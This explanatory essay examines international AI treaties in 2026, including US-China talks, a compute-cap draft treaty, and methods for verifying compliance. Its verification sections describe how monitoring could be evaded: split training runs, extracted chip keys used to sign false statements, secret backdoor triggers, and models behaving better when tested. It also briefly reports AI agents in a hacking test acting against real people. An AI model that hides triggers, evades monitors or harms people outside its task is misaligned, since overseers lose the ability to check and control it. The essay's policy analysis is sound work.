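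The summits after Seoul moved away from catastrophic risk. India planned its February 2026 AI Impact Summit around the theme "Welfare for all, happiness for all". The 22 countries returned to the subject of safety in September, but they set no common rules or penalties (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ*).

### Washington and Beijing

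Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement that omits either country can't produce a universal rule.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also says "we have to watch it". In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A year earlier, American officials at the UN Security Council had rejected central control of AI by international bodies. The American government gives its own AI testing institute about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what AISI gets, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

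Trump does negotiate with China directly. After a summit with Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*). The two countries are also setting up a channel to warn each other quickly of serious AI incidents.

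A warning channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. That mistake became a realistic danger once American companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems. But the channel doesn't require either country to prevent such incidents.

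Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That is close to one of the two limits Anthropic refused to drop from its Pentagon contract.

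The military agreement is weak evidence that a binding rule is near. VOA reports that the written statements after the talks left it out, so the public knows about it mainly from Bessent's interview. The term "major" is also undefined, and neither army has any obvious way to check what the other's software decides.

Xi's government describes its aim in similar terms. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi asked Trump to work with him to "ensure that AI remains under human control". China generally prefers wider institutions. It signed the Paris statement, supports a central role for the UN, and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. China has less reason to welcome inspections tied to American chips while Washington uses chips as leverage against it.

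Bessent made the conflict plain when he said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that Trump also said in November that he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, though he hadn't yet discussed it with his advisers. In the same week, he announced that he and Xi would create joint safety mechanisms.

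American control over models limits Britain too. In autumn 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until an American review was complete. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI later got access to the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". An international inspectorate that worked only by invitation would have the same weakness.

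### A treaty with numbers in it

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit how much compute anyone may use to train a model:

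| Training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² operations | Free |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if the developer declares it and accepts monitoring |
| Over 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ operations | Forbidden |

These limits are strict. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the cap. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

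Members would also have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and put it under monitoring. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a hidden group of 16 would need two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴. But a hundred such groups working together could reach it in about a week, which is one reason the draft also restricts research into training methods that spread the work over many small sites.

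The members would set up a technical body with inspectors to track chips and review declared training runs. They would protect whistleblowers and could use their own intelligence agencies to look for secret projects. A member that found a violation could respond with measures ranging from trade sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military force.

The same measures could apply to countries outside the treaty, which would also lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on coercing the least willing country. This could work against a small country that buys all its chips. Against a country with nuclear weapons, the threat would be either empty or extremely dangerous, and inspectors who mistook an innocent data centre for a violation could start a war.

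The draft is meant to prevent dangerous models from being built, not to put rules inside them, so China and the United States wouldn't have to agree on what a chatbot may say about Taiwan. That is its main political advantage over a treaty on embedded rules. It also means the draft does nothing about models already in use, including published weights that people have downloaded.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't have the political will for such a treaty. They think it would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but that advances in AI could make it less effective. Progress since then has probably already made it less effective.

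### Why inspectors would start with chips

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement rely on chips because chips are physical objects from very few suppliers, whereas a copy of a model's weights fits on a portable drive. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory that the chips need.

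The American advantage in AI chips may shrink. Huawei already designs chips that Chinese factories make, and each new American restriction gives China more reason to expand that industry. Export controls also encourage smuggling, which makes it harder to keep accurate records of chips. Using chips to slow China down therefore makes it harder for the United States to use them to check compliance with a joint agreement.

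Inspectors also can't tell from chips which rule a model contains, because training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents takes almost the same hardware, electricity and time as training one to answer them. Checking a rule would take four steps, and only one of them, testing the model, examines the rule itself.

### Counting and locating the chips

Inspectors could begin with the manufacturers' sales records, ask each buyer where its chips are, and visit data centres to compare serial numbers. Satellite images and electricity records could reveal undeclared sites. Inspectors can also check that a chip is near a known place by sending it a coded signal from a server there and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from less than 750 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away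 but can't make it seem closer.

This step is the most developed. Nuclear inspectors have long counted and sealed physical materials, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software customers could use to show where their chips were.

Checking chips against sales records fails when the records are incomplete from the start. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. An owner could defeat a location check by extracting a chip's secret key and using it to answer the check's signals from another machine in the approved place. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories, because they can't compare a foreign seller's records for chips that a country makes itself.

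### Measuring the training run

The number of chips gives inspectors an upper limit on the compute available, but they would still have to find out whether the owner had used it for one huge training run or for millions of customers' requests.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one way to check compliance. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explained every fingerprint. The inspectors could rerun short parts of the training to check that the record was genuine.

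The sample can be fairly small. If 1 percent of a company's chips had taken part in a secret run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with 95 percent probability, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Inspectors could check this sample without seeing most of the developer's work.

No developer yet submits to anything like this. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends setting up research programmes on verification and building a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that nobody has built one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues identified six mostly independent layers of checks, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblowers, but found that much of the technology still needed building and testing.

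A developer could evade the compute measurement by splitting a run between sites, disguising training as the ordinary work of running models for customers, or using chips that inspectors don't know about. It could also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which takes less compute and would give the model abilities that inspectors wouldn't expect from its compute total.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

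Even perfect measurement of compute would gradually miss the models that matter, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times. A sixfold yearly gain is slightly faster than the top of that range and is useful as a pessimistic case.

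Suppose a dangerous ability needs a training run of 10²⁶ operations now. The compute needed after t years is 10²⁶ divided by 3ᵗ or 6ᵗ. The table also gives the number of H100 chips that could do the work in 90 days, if each ran at 40 percent of its top speed:

| Years from now | Compute at a threefold gain | Chips | Compute at a sixfold gain | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
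| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

A treaty that banned runs over 10²⁶ operations would therefore fail to cover the dangerous ability almost at once. To cover it after two years, the members would have to lower the threshold to a ninth or a thirty-sixth of its original level. The secret site would also become harder to find. With cooling and other equipment, 32,000 chips draw about 45 megawatts, which is difficult to hide, but 890 draw little more than 1 megawatt, about as much as many factories use.

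The 10²⁴ cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues would last longer. The dangerous run would fall below it after about 4.2 years if training efficiency improves threefold a year, or 2.6 years if it improves sixfold. The draft also restricts research that makes training more efficient, which would delay that point if inspectors could enforce the restriction. But a ban on research is much harder to check than a limit on chips, because a researcher can work out a better training method on paper.

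The calculation may overstate the problem. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and gains there might not carry over to every dangerous ability. Developers also find many improvements through large experiments, so a cap on compute could itself slow efficiency gains. A falling threshold would eventually cover thousands of harmless projects, and governments would have to decide whether that was worth it.

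### Testing the finished model

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart already test how frontier models respond to forbidden requests, so governments have more practice at this than at measuring training runs. But testing has its own risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which AI agents acted against real people outside the test. AISI paused its most dangerous tests, tightened its controls on internet access, and resumed most of its work by October.

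Testing can prove that a model breaks a rule, but not that it never will. If a model breaks the rule once in 10,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests will find no violation about 90 percent of the time. Inspectors would need about 30,000 answers without a violation to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. They would also have to choose requests like those a clever attacker would make.

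A dishonest developer could train the model to obey the rule except when a request contained a secret phrase. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide such a trigger so that no practical test of its answers will find it. For some simple kinds of model, inspectors couldn't find the trigger even by examining the weights. The model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, without anyone intending it.

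Testing would therefore work fairly well against a careless developer, but a treaty has to deal with governments that have decided to cheat, and testing would work badly against them.

### Confirming that the deployed copy is the tested one

A developer could submit a well-behaved model for testing and then sell a different one. To prevent this, inspectors could record a hash of the tested model's weights, a short code calculated from all of them. Changing even one weight produces a different code. When a data centre loaded a model, its chips would recalculate the code and sign a statement that it matched the recorded one.

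Chips that sign statements like this are already on sale, and cloud customers use them to check that nobody has tampered with their data or software. The owner of a cloud chip usually wants the system to work, but under a treaty the owner is the party inspectors suspect. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to a server extract its secret keys using equipment that costs less than $1,000. An owner who did this could sign false statements.

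A matching code also doesn't show whether the software around the model has changed. A deployer could remove a filter or give the approved model new instructions without changing its weights. The code wouldn't reveal an unapproved model running on hardware the inspectors hadn't found, so this step depends on an accurate count of the chips. The check can't cover weights that a developer has published.

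### Whether an agreement needs a crisis

Pessimists point first to the two leading countries' incentives, since each thinks it might win and suspects the other would cheat. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. Chip controls were still causing friction at the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A penalty deters cheating only if detection is likely enough, and the checks needed for that have mostly not been built.

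Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects mistakes with military AI to kill people repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". There is some historical support for this view. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, and they signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

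A crisis might not lead to an agreement on AI, though. Everyone could see where the missiles in Cuba came from, but British officials still didn't know who was behind the AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026. After a disaster of uncertain origin, governments might blame one another instead of negotiating. In the worst kind of disaster, people would permanently lose control of AI and no one would be able to sign an agreement.

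Optimists argue that fear of losing control gives rivals a common interest that ordinary arms races lack. An AI system that obeys nobody is as dangerous to China as to the United States, and a government gains nothing by building one first. Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, agreed in Beijing in March 2024 that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Fudenberg and Koh's models also support the optimists, because in them greater danger makes restraint easier when each side can see what the other does.

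The optimists seem right that the two governments share an interest in controlling AI, and both now say so. But each may still think that its own AI is under control and only the other's is dangerous. A shared interest also doesn't let either side check whether the other has kept its word. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

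The 1963 test ban covered only what each side could check. It forbade nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. If Washington and Beijing did the same for AI, their first binding agreement would probably limit or require notice of very large training runs at known data centres. A rule about what every model must refuse would be harder to check, as a ban on underground tests was. The UN General Assembly did not adopt a treaty banning all underground tests until 1996.
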